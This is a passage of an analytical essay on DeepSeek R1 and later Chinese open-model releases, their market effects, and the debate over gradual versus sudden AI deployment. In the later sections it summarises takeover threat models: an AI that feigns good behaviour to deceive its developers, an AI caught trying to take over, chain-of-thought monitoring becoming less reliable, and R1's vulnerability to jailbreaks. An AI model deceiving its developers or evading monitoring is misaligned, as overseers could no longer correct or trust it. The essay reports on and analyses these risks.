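The growth figures can greatly overstate the number of different models, because companies often upload one model in several sizes and formats. Comparing 2024 with 2025 also can't show what would have happened without R1, and part of the shift toward open models had already begun. Alibaba had been publishing its Qwen models since 2023, and the start-up MiniMax opened the weights of a large model in mid-January 2025, a few days before R1.

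Chinese companies also had their own reasons to publish weights. US export controls limit how many advanced chips they can buy, so a popular model can easily outgrow its developer's servers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation, told Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, that an open release lets a developer use computing power other companies have already built. Hugging Face likewise thought Chinese developers had converged on similar strategies because they faced the same constraints, not because they had agreed to cooperate. R1 most likely proved to these companies that a strategy they already had reason to consider could bring them users worldwide.

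By 2026, the strategy had political backing. On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that China should encourage open source, as Gordon (2026) reported in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*. He also criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI. By then, the policy had as much to do with rivalry with the United States as with what DeepSeek had done eighteen months earlier.

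American developers both used the Chinese models and tried to compete with them. The coding company Cursor acknowledged in March 2026 that one of its agents ran on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The American Truly Open Models project cited DeepSeek as one reason for its campaign for more open models from the United States. In October 2026, Brand and Lambert described Beam, from the start-up Reflection AI, as the strongest American open model under a permissive licence, but not the strongest open model overall.

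### R1 and three later releases

R1-0528 was an updated R1 that DeepSeek released on 28 May 2025. V4 was DeepSeek's next major model, and Kimi K3 came from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up. The last column covers only the first trading day after each release because the four releases can't be compared over a longer period.

| Release | Distance from the best model available | Weights and service together? | Traces visible? | Demand | First trading day |
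|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 20 January 2025 | About level with o1 | Yes | Yes | First in the US App Store within a week | Nvidia up about 2% |
| R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | Slightly behind o3 | Yes | Yes | Nothing like January's | Nvidia up about 3%, after its own results |
| V4 preview, 24 April 2026 | Three to six months behind, by DeepSeek's estimate | Yes | Yes, in thinking mode | Heavy use by developers, no comparable rush to the app | No broad fall |
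| Kimi K3, 17 July 2026 | Third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | No, weights ten days later | Yes, at the latest once the weights were out | New subscriptions suspended within three days | Nvidia down 2.2% |

The market's first-day reaction was worse for K3 than for R1. Nvidia's shares rose on 21 January 2025, the first day American investors could respond to R1. By the close on 27 January, the fifth trading day, they were about 14% below their pre-release price. Comparing R1's fifth day with K3's first is misleading, because the reaction to R1 had had a week to build.

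#### R1-0528

DeepSeek treated R1-0528 as a minor upgrade. The company kept R1's design but used more computation for training, and the new version reasoned for longer. By DeepSeek's figures, it scored 87.5% on the 2025 AIME, against 88.9% for OpenAI's o3. This was a large improvement on R1 and left DeepSeek about as close to the leading model as it had been in January.

The release had little visible effect on markets. Nvidia's shares rose, but the company reported its quarterly results the same day, so the rise is nearly useless as a measure of what investors thought of DeepSeek.

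#### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek (2026) released the V4 preview much as it had released R1, with open weights, a technical report, an API and free use in the chat service on the same day. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek wrote in the report that V4 fell slightly short of the best American models and trailed them by about three to six months.

V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for OpenAI's leading model and $25 for Anthropic's, according to Gordon. The release mainly affected shares in China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, rose 10% in Hong Kong because DeepSeek had used those chips. Two competitors, MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas, fell more than 9%. The Deccan Herald reported that stock markets in South Korea and Taiwan reached record highs on the next trading day.

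DeepSeek made V4-Pro generally available on 13 August. Anyone had been able to download the preview for almost four months, so little about the release was surprising.

#### Kimi K3

Sources disagree about how good Moonshot's Kimi K3 was. In *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首*, 李 (2026) called it the first open model to surpass the leading closed ones in every area. The evidence was its first place in a ranking by the evaluation site Arena, but that ranking covered only front-end coding (building what users see on a website). Moonshot's own benchmarks put K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026).

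Third place was still much better than most people had expected. Gordon reported that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had thought a Chinese model this close to the best American ones was another six months away. In *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?*, Liu (2026) described concern in Silicon Valley that China's lag had shrunk from months to weeks.

Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July in China, when it was still 16 July in the United States, so Asian markets reacted first. Indexes in South Korea and Taiwan closed down more than 6%, and Japan's closed down 4%, according to *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). The chipmaker TSMC fell 7%, although it had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9%.

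American shares fell less. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026) gives a fall of 2.21% for Nvidia on Friday 17 July and 1.4% for the Nasdaq Composite. (Taboga's figure of 4.6% for Nvidia presumably covers more than that one day.)

K3 was only one cause of these losses. The Nasdaq had fallen 1.47% on Thursday, when investors learned that Google had delayed a new Gemini model, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026). InternetUA, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that an index of chip companies had lost about 10% over the week, but K3 could have affected little more than the last of those five days. A strategist quoted in CNA's *Wall St ends lower for the day and week* (2026) thought the market had "chip fatigue".

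The decline continued for the rest of the month. Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026) reported that by 28 July the Nasdaq 100 was 9.5% below its early June record. K3 may have contributed, but the fall had already begun for other reasons when it appeared.

### What happened when K3's service came before its weights

Moonshot offered K3 on its own service from the first day and promised the weights by 27 July. For ten days, people could use the model only through Moonshot.

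The company had to stop accepting new subscribers almost at once. Late on Sunday 19 July, it announced that demand over the previous 48 hours had come close to the limits of its computing capacity, as ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026) reported. It kept serving existing subscribers and said it would admit new ones in batches. DeepSeek had also temporarily restricted registration in January 2025, but anyone turned away then could find R1 elsewhere because other companies already had the weights.

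Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, the date it had promised. 李 reports that they appeared late in the evening, Chinese time, and Chang's *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026) confirms the day. The model's Hugging Face page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), had shown a countdown. About seven hours before the release, 1,821 people had signed up for a notification, and nearly 3,700 were waiting half an hour before it.

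Releasing the weights let other companies supply the missing capacity. The hosting companies Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks all had K3 running on the day of release, and Huawei and Alibaba adapted it to their own chips. Moonshot also published a technical report and three of the software tools used in training, which is more than DeepSeek had done for R1. K3 came under a modified MIT licence, so users had to check the added terms.

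Most individuals gained much less from K3's weights than from R1's. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as R1. *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026) cites an analyst who said that running it well took racks of Nvidia hardware costing $4 million to $6 million each. Unlike R1's release, the planned K3 release included no small distilled models.

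The ten-day gap also helps to separate effects that came all at once with R1. Shares fell, subscribers overwhelmed the service and K3 topped a public ranking before anyone outside Moonshot could download it, so none of these effects required having the weights. They might still have depended on the promise of the weights, since investors knew from the start that other companies would soon be able to offer K3 without paying for its development.

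The interval also let Moonshot host the model briefly before releasing the weights, a step DeepSeek had skipped with R1. But ten days is little time to find dangerous behaviour, and cancelling the open release would have been embarrassing because Moonshot had already announced the date.

### Had people adapted, or did the later models change less?

None of the later releases produced anything like the 17% fall in Nvidia's share price or the rise of DeepSeek's app. This may be because people had come to expect cheap, capable Chinese models after R1, or because the later models were less of an advance on what already existed.

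Analysts offered two explanations for the quiet reception of V4. In an article published in the Deccan Herald, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said investors had already priced in the arrival of new competitors, and Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors also thought the "wow factor" was already in the price. The article also cited Artificial Analysis, which ranked V4-Pro among the leading open models but without a clear lead over rivals such as Kimi and Qwen. R1, by contrast, had seemed far ahead of its Chinese competitors when it appeared.

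Investors' reaction to V4's use of Huawei chips is evidence that they had adapted. A week before the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei's chips first. V4 then launched with full support from Huawei, at about an eighth of the price of its American rivals. That would probably have alarmed an investor in January 2025, but it did not alarm most investors in April 2026.

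K3 is the main evidence against the idea that people had simply become used to strong Chinese models. V4 had passed quietly three months earlier, but K3 led to steep falls in share prices across Asia and more demand than Moonshot could serve. Shares in Knowledge Atlas, the listed company behind the Z.ai models, fell more than 9% after V4 and almost 30% after K3. The most obvious difference between the two models is that K3 was much closer to the leading American systems than people had expected, which suggests that the size of the surprise still mattered.

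Even so, Nvidia lost only 2.2% on K3's first day. Its shareholders may have learned from 2025, when those who sold on the DeepSeek news missed a long recovery, or K3 may have given them less reason to worry. R1 had cost about 4% as much as o1, and investors associated it with a $6 million training bill. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, or 30% of Fable 5's price, and needed a lot of Nvidia's newest hardware. The analyst quoted by Ji and Pedone thought K3 didn't "really change anything" about the economics of computing.

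Price alone can't explain the pattern either. The market reacted less to V4 than to K3, even though V4 undercut its rivals by much more than K3 did.

People may also have adapted by reacting faster, without becoming calmer. Investors took five trading days to respond to R1 but responded to K3 on the first trading day. Since January 2025 they had known what a strong Chinese open model might mean for chip companies, and they were watching for the next one.

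The two explanations are connected, because R1 both prepared the public for its successors and helped make them less exceptional. V4 stood out less because many other Chinese companies had published good models by then. Some of them had learned how from DeepSeek's own paper or decided to publish after seeing R1's success.

Four releases are too few to determine how much each explanation contributed. Every later model appeared after R1, so nobody can observe how people who had never heard of DeepSeek would have reacted to K3. The releases also differed in price, size, hardware and distance from the best model, and investor sentiment was very different each time. With so many differences among so few cases, almost any explanation can be made to fit. R1-0528 adds particularly little evidence because it was a modest change to a familiar model and people had had four months to get used to R1,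 so both explanations predict a quiet reception.

Forecasts made before each release would help most. If researchers had regularly asked investors and AI specialists how good and how expensive they expected the next Chinese model to be, they could measure how far each release exceeded expectations and check whether equally surprising models caused smaller reactions over time. For K3 there are only a few remarks by well-known executives, and for R1 hardly anyone outside the field had been asked.

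## What one abrupt release can show about gradual and sudden exposure

The shock of R1's first weeks and the calmer reception of most later models are both relevant to an older argument about how companies should release AI to the public. OpenAI favours releasing it gradually, while some critics think gradual release gives little protection against the failures that matter most. R1 abruptly gave people outside the leading companies a level of AI ability that few of them had used before, so it seems a natural test of the argument, though it tests some parts much better than others.

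### The case for releasing AI in steps

OpenAI calls its policy of releasing AI early and in stages iterative deployment. The argument in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can predict well how AI will develop or what will go wrong. Most expert predictions have failed, so planning without real-world experience is very hard.
2. By operating a weaker system in the real world, developers learn things that help them make the next one safe.
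3. People and governments need time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulation, and they can do this best while the stakes are fairly low.
4. Developers should therefore release a series of increasingly powerful systems, which leaves fewer situations where they have only "one shot to get it right".

OpenAI said it would change its plans significantly if releases began to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race.

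About six weeks after R1 came out, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a single leap. A developer who expects a leap can prepare only by practicing on weaker systems, treating them with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI said this was why it had held back its GPT-2 model in 2019. It now expected a series of systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe.

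Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this account. He argued that OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Fortune (2025) also reported his worry that the new text inclined OpenAI to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The 2023 argument doesn't support such a rule, because it favours small steps, and holding back a full model for a few months is one way to take them.

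Altman (2026) gave the latest version in *Our principles*. He wrote that society has to contend with "each successive level of AI capability" and needs time to do so. He called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but said it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. That account is closer to Brundage's history than to the one OpenAI gave a year earlier. Altman added that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that developers might sometimes have to work with governments to solve serious problems before going further.

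### The single-shot premise

The opposing argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He first published it in 2022, and MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later edited copy. Its core is this:

1. Above some level of capability, an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone.
2. Nobody would survive such a failure to learn from it, so developers can only experiment safely on weaker AI.
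3. Some problems appear only in stronger AI. A system might, for example, begin to behave well in order to deceive its developers once it is capable enough to gain from doing so.
4. Developers must therefore make the first dangerously capable system safe at the first attempt, using methods they have tried only under easier conditions.

Yudkowsky also thinks the attempt will almost certainly fail with present methods. That is a separate claim, and someone could accept the four steps above and still be fairly hopeful.

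In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky rejected two common readings of the premise: that AI will become dangerous overnight, and that today's models can teach us nothing. He drew mostly on examples from other fields, such as the Mars Observer probe. When NASA launched it in 1992, the agency had experience of earlier probes, tests on Earth and an excellent grasp of the physics. But NASA lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapour had leaked and built up during eleven months without gravity, which no test on Earth had reproduced.

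NASA could send software updates to an earlier spacecraft, the Viking 1 lander, but in 1982 one of those updates accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and no further update could reach the lander. Yudkowsky's example of gradual change is the German invasion of France in 1940. The troops crossed the border one battalion after another, but the French army did not have time to rebuild its defences in between.

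In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) argued that the premise would begin to apply at the moment, if there is one, when AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. Before then, developers can learn from smaller failures, such as an AI caught trying to take over. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, usually by practising in conditions that are similar enough but less dangerous. Carlsmith took the core of the worry to be that developers may not be able to practise this way with AI.

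The main question is how much of what people learn from weaker systems applies to stronger ones. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made this point, writing that the disagreement had to be about quantities and that the essay gave no way to determine them. OpenAI is closer to Yudkowsky here than its optimism suggests, since in March 2025 it described lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, objected that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single threshold after which everything is lost. That is true, but Yudkowsky wouldn't expect experience with systems below the threshold to reveal it.

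The word "continuous", which OpenAI used for its newer view, has added to the confusion. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* explained that forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend suggested by past data. Such progress can still be extremely fast, and predicting it doesn't make it safe. R1 is a small example of the difference between continuous progress and gradual exposure, because its development may well have followed a trend while most people encountered it without warning.

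### Four things that can jump

"Sudden" can describe at least four changes, and how sudden R1 was varies widely among them. The attention row uses the rough download rates for DeepSeek's app.

| What can jump | Just before R1 | After R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best capability in existence | OpenAI was selling o1 and had previewed o3 | The same | None |
| Who can use it | Paying customers had o1; others had weaker reasoning models | Anyone could download R1 or use it free | Large |
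| Price per million output tokens | $60 (o1) | $2.19 (R1) | 27 times cheaper |
| Public attention | At most 50,000 downloads a day | About 1.5 million a day by the end of January | At least 30-fold, mostly after a delay |

On this reading, R1 barely advanced capability but sharply changed access, price and attention. Events in the autumn of 2024 support this. The larger jump in ability came then, when OpenAI's best published AIME score rose from under 10% with GPT-4o to almost 80% with the full o1. Yet neither o1 release set off a rush or a fall in chip shares like those of January 2025.

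The reading needs one correction, because it measures capability by the best model anywhere. A hospital that could not send records to an outside company, or a student in China, where ChatGPT was unavailable, could not use o1. The best reasoning model they could download before R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, solved about half of the AIME problems. R1 solved about four-fifths, so the capability available to them jumped on 20 January.

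Access and price also overlap. Many people could already have used o1 in December for $20 a month, so R1 mainly lowered the price for them. Releasing the weights was a different kind of change, since OpenAI had not offered o1's weights at any price.

The fall in price is weaker evidence of technical progress than it seems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 27-fold drop would take nearly two and a half years, but this one happened about four months after OpenAI began selling reasoning models. If OpenAI's markup accounted for most of the gap, as Epoch AI thought, the cost of running such a model had fallen much less than the price. Prices can drop abruptly when a second seller enters a market, even without a new invention.

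R1 was also less sudden for people who followed AI closely than for the general public. Close followers had already seen o1-preview, DeepSeek's own limited preview and o1, so R1 was the fourth step in about four months. People who first heard of reasoning models on 27 January saw only one. DeepSeek's preview, two months before R1, was the kind of step a believer in iterative deployment might have recommended, but a developer has little control over which steps the public notices.

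### An expected point on a trend, or a Sputnik moment?

Two days after Nvidia's share price fell, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was the real innovation and that R1 essentially replicated o1. He called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

Amodei's argument rested partly on comparing V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which his company, Anthropic, had trained 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. If training costs fell fourfold a year, an equally good model should by then have cost three or four times less. V3 was somewhat worse, a difference Amodei put at a factor of two, so training it for about an eighth of Sonnet's cost would have been on trend. V3's official training run cost $5.6 million, so if Sonnet cost less than about $45 million, V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted.

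The rate of fourfold a year is the weak part, because Amodei offered it as a guess. In 2020, his team had estimated 1.68-fold a year from better algorithms alone. At that rate, the same calculation gives a model about three times cheaper. If Sonnet cost, say, $30 million, V3 was a little over five times cheaper, which puts it ahead of the slower trend and behind the faster one. The true rate is probably nearer to Amodei's guess, because the slower one leaves out better hardware and engineering, but "on trend" is still less exact than it sounds.

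*Anthropic CEO*, a reply on Hugging Face, objected that the Sonnet that beat V3 at coding was a newer version than the one in Amodei's timeline. If so, DeepSeek was behind by less than the 7 to 10 months he gave. The reply also proposed separate curves for closed American models and open Chinese models, which, according to the reply, had caught up. The gap between those curves matters more to exposure than whether V3 was good value, because it determines how long a new ability is limited to a few companies.

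Amodei expected the American leaders' advantage to grow. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it could bring large gains. He thought several companies could produce good reasoning models, but only until the leaders had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on this training. Their advantage hasn't clearly grown, since the best Chinese open models were still only months behind in 2026.

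R1 was not the first model to show its chain of thought, although Amodei also suspected that being first was why it drew so much attention. DeepSeek's own preview had already shown its reasoning for two months without making the company famous.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen offered the best-known alternative when he called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, alarmed Americans in October 1957, and within a year the United States had founded NASA. The United States had its own satellite in orbit less than four months after Sputnik, so the shock came less from a large technical lead than from who had shown the ability. Amodei made nearly the same point about DeepSeek. He wrote that the new development was a Chinese company being first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs, which he thought was geopolitically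 significant.

The People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, rejected the comparison to Sputnik. There are good reasons to reject it, whatever the paper's motives. The Soviet Union was first into orbit, while DeepSeek matched a product that OpenAI was already selling. The Soviet Union also kept its rocket designs secret, whereas DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of its training. American researchers were building on both within days.

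Amodei and Andreessen disagree less than their language suggests, because Amodei was mostly describing cost and Andreessen was mostly describing attention. A technically unremarkable model can still change what governments and investors do. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, covered both cost and attention, linking the fall in technology shares to V3's perceived cost and R1's low price.

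R1 is largely missing from the debate over gradual release. OpenAI's March 2025 text and MIRI's reply both discussed the new "chain-of-thought models" without naming DeepSeek. Yudkowsky used space probes and a war as examples in his 2026 argument. If R1 were strong evidence for either side, someone in that exchange would probably have cited it.

### How far one case can move a belief

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it was likelier under the first. Suppose someone is undecided between two views:

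- Releasing AI suddenly makes serious disruption more likely.
- The speed of release makes little difference, and disruption depends on other things, such as how nervous investors are.

Suppose also that disruption like that of January 2025 had a probability of 0.6 if the first view is right and 0.5 if the second is. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the first view:

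(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 0.55

Although R1 was the most talked-about AI release in two years, it would raise this person's confidence only from 50% to about 55%. Getting to 90% would take about a dozen independent cases of the same strength.

The update is small because the second view also explains the disruption fairly well. Nvidia's shares were expensive, V3's low training cost was already public, and the app's place in the download chart made an easy news story. If disruption had been very unlikely on the second view, say a probability of 0.05, the same event would have raised the person's confidence in the first view to 92%. Even a dramatic event is weak evidence for either view if people on both sides could have expected it.

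Someone could reasonably choose other numbers. But to treat R1 as strong evidence that the speed of release matters, they would have to explain why a market fall and a rush of downloads would have been surprising if it didn't.

### Selection and the missing comparison

Even the small update is probably too much, since people study R1 because it caused a shock. If researchers only wrote about releases that caused shocks, every case they looked at would include one whichever view was right, so the shock would not be evidence for either view. To learn from these cases, researchers also have to count the abrupt releases that drew little attention.

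DeepSeek released V3, the May 2025 update to R1 and the V4 preview in much the same way as R1, with the weights and the hosted model available together. None was followed by a comparable shock, so releasing both at once is not enough to cause one.

These cases still can't establish how often a release causes a shock. By a standard method, one shock in one release is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. One shock in four releases narrows the range only to about 1% to 81%, and that calculation treats the releases as independent draws from the same pool, which they weren't, because each changed what people expected of the next.

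The other difficulty is that nobody can observe January 2025 without R1, or with a slower release of it. If DeepSeek had kept the model on its own servers for three months, the app might still have reached first place. Kimi K3's launch suggests so, because investors and users reacted before Moonshot published the weights.

It is just as hard to say what people would have used without R1. OpenAI gave free users o3-mini eleven days after R1's release, so without R1 they might have waited less than two weeks. But if R1 prompted OpenAI to offer o3-mini for free, they might have waited months.

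DeepSeek released R1 everywhere at once, so there was no control group. If it had released R1 in some countries a month before others, researchers could have compared them, although people in the later countries would still have heard about the model before they could use it.

A single case can disprove a general claim, as R1 did with the idea that a developer can keep an ability like o1's to itself for years just by hiding its methods. One case can also show that a mechanism is possible. Few people in 2024 would have described how a follower could match a leading product, publish its model under a licence with almost no conditions and reach a mass audience through a phone app. Anyone planning a release now has to allow for that, although R1 doesn't show how often it will happen.

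### Can leading developers control the pace?

R1 is most informative about the claim that leading developers are always in control. DeepSeek gave away a model about as capable as o1, without OpenAI's limits on access, 130 days after o1-preview and 46 days after the full o1. If "control" means deciding when the public gets a given ability, OpenAI did not have it, and the claim is false.

A leading developer still chooses when its best model comes out. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, and R1 gave nobody access to o3. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release one model at all, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). This control lasts only as long as the developer's lead, which for o1 was a matter of months.

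Iterative deployment is meant to give society time to adapt, but it can also shorten a developer's lead over its competitors. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it showed every other developer that training a model to reason at length was worth the money. DeepSeek still had to work out how to do it, but it knew that a solution existed. In late 2025, OpenAI's *Ten years* described iterative deployment as "the industry standard". Even if every leading company follows this policy, the pace of change that the public experiences also depends on how soon another developer catches up and publishes its weights.

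In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky relies on this kind of spread to argue that one careful developer can't solve the problem by holding back. He expects that within two years of the leading developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. DeepSeek caught up with o1 considerably faster than that, which fits his argument. But copying a reasoning model may have been unusually easy when the technique was so new.

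OpenAI's recent writing suggests that it accepts the limits of acting alone. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued that it would hold off on scaling its models further if necessary, but that broader measures were needed. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had agreed on shared safety standards. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among the leading laboratories and for government intervention. Pachocki doesn't mention R1; he is concerned with AI that increasingly drives its own development, and he could have reached the same view without DeepSeek.

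### Does society absorb sudden releases?

Whether society absorbed R1's release depends on what "absorb" means. If it means that nothing collapsed, society clearly did. Nvidia's shares recovered, the download rush passed and most later releases caused less alarm. This refutes only the claim that putting near-leading AI into everyone's hands at once must cause lasting disorder, which few careful people hold.

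OpenAI had a more demanding standard in 2023. It wanted people to have time to understand AI, experience its benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. By that standard, R1's record is mixed. Millions of people tried a reasoning model for the first time, the sort of first-hand experience OpenAI had in mind. Most institutions were much slower to respond. Regulators in Italy and South Korea acted within weeks, but they were enforcing existing data protection laws.

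R1 was also easy to absorb because specialists had been using o1 for months, businesses could ignore the new model, and the losses fell mostly on investors, who accept such risks when they invest. A sudden release would be harder to absorb if people had to respond quickly to stay safe.

Cybersecurity is the clearest example. OpenAI's policy paper describes a "defender's window", a brief period when defenders can use advanced AI to find and repair weaknesses in computer systems before attackers have wide access to the same abilities. The plan depends on a delay between a few companies having an ability and everyone having it, and with reasoning models that delay was about four months. That would be enough time to repair some widely used software, but hardly enough for every hospital and water company to install the repairs. R1 didn't require anyone to do anything comparable, so the calm after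 its release is little evidence of whether defenders could.

### Does gradual release protect against irreversible failure?

R1 hardly tests this claim, which is the one that matters most to Yudkowsky. The model caused no catastrophe, and nobody has shown that it could have. OpenAI's argument implies that a model at R1's level will do no irreversible harm, and so does Yudkowsky's, because the single-shot premise applies only to systems powerful enough to kill everyone. Since both sides are nearly certain of the same outcome, observing it is almost no evidence for either view. If the probability of no catastrophe were 0.999 on one view and 0.998 on the other (again, illustrative numbers), someone who started at even odds would move to 50.03% in favor of the first.

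More harmless releases add only limited evidence that later ones will be safe. After a hundred releases without a catastrophe, the usual statistical rule puts the chance of a catastrophe at the next release below about 3%, with 95% confidence. But the rule assumes that the next release is like the earlier ones, and the dispute is about systems that are not. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars, which doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion.

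R1 would also be a poor test of iterative deployment because its weights were released all at once. If something terrible had followed, supporters of iterative deployment could fairly have answered that DeepSeek had skipped the gradual release they recommend. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, similarly distinguishes the AI of that time, which OpenAI wanted to spread widely, including through open models, from superintelligence, whose risks it treats as potentially catastrophic. Someone with that view can consider R1's open release harmless or even welcome without concluding anything about a far more capable model.

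Nobody can undo the publication of R1's weights, although publishing them was not an irreversible disaster. The release exposes a weak point in the case for learning by deployment, which assumes that a developer can act on what it learns. Once the weights are published, the developer can apply the lesson only to its next model. OpenAI accepts part of this in its own text on safety, where it asks developers who share weights to consider beforehand how a malicious user might modify them.

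Following particular faults from one model to the next would provide better evidence. It would support OpenAI's second premise if tests on weaker models reliably revealed the problems of stronger ones, and Yudkowsky's third premise if new kinds of problem kept appearing only in the stronger models. Pachocki reported a worrying sign of the latter sort, that OpenAI could rely less and less on monitoring chains of thought as its models grew more capable.

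In DeepSeek's safety tests, R1 without a filter was much easier to jailbreak than V3, so a developer who had tested only V3 would have badly underestimated the problem. But these were ordinary tests of the finished model, and DeepSeek could have run them before publishing the weights. Yudkowsky's argument concerns faults that no safe test would find, and no such fault is known in R1.
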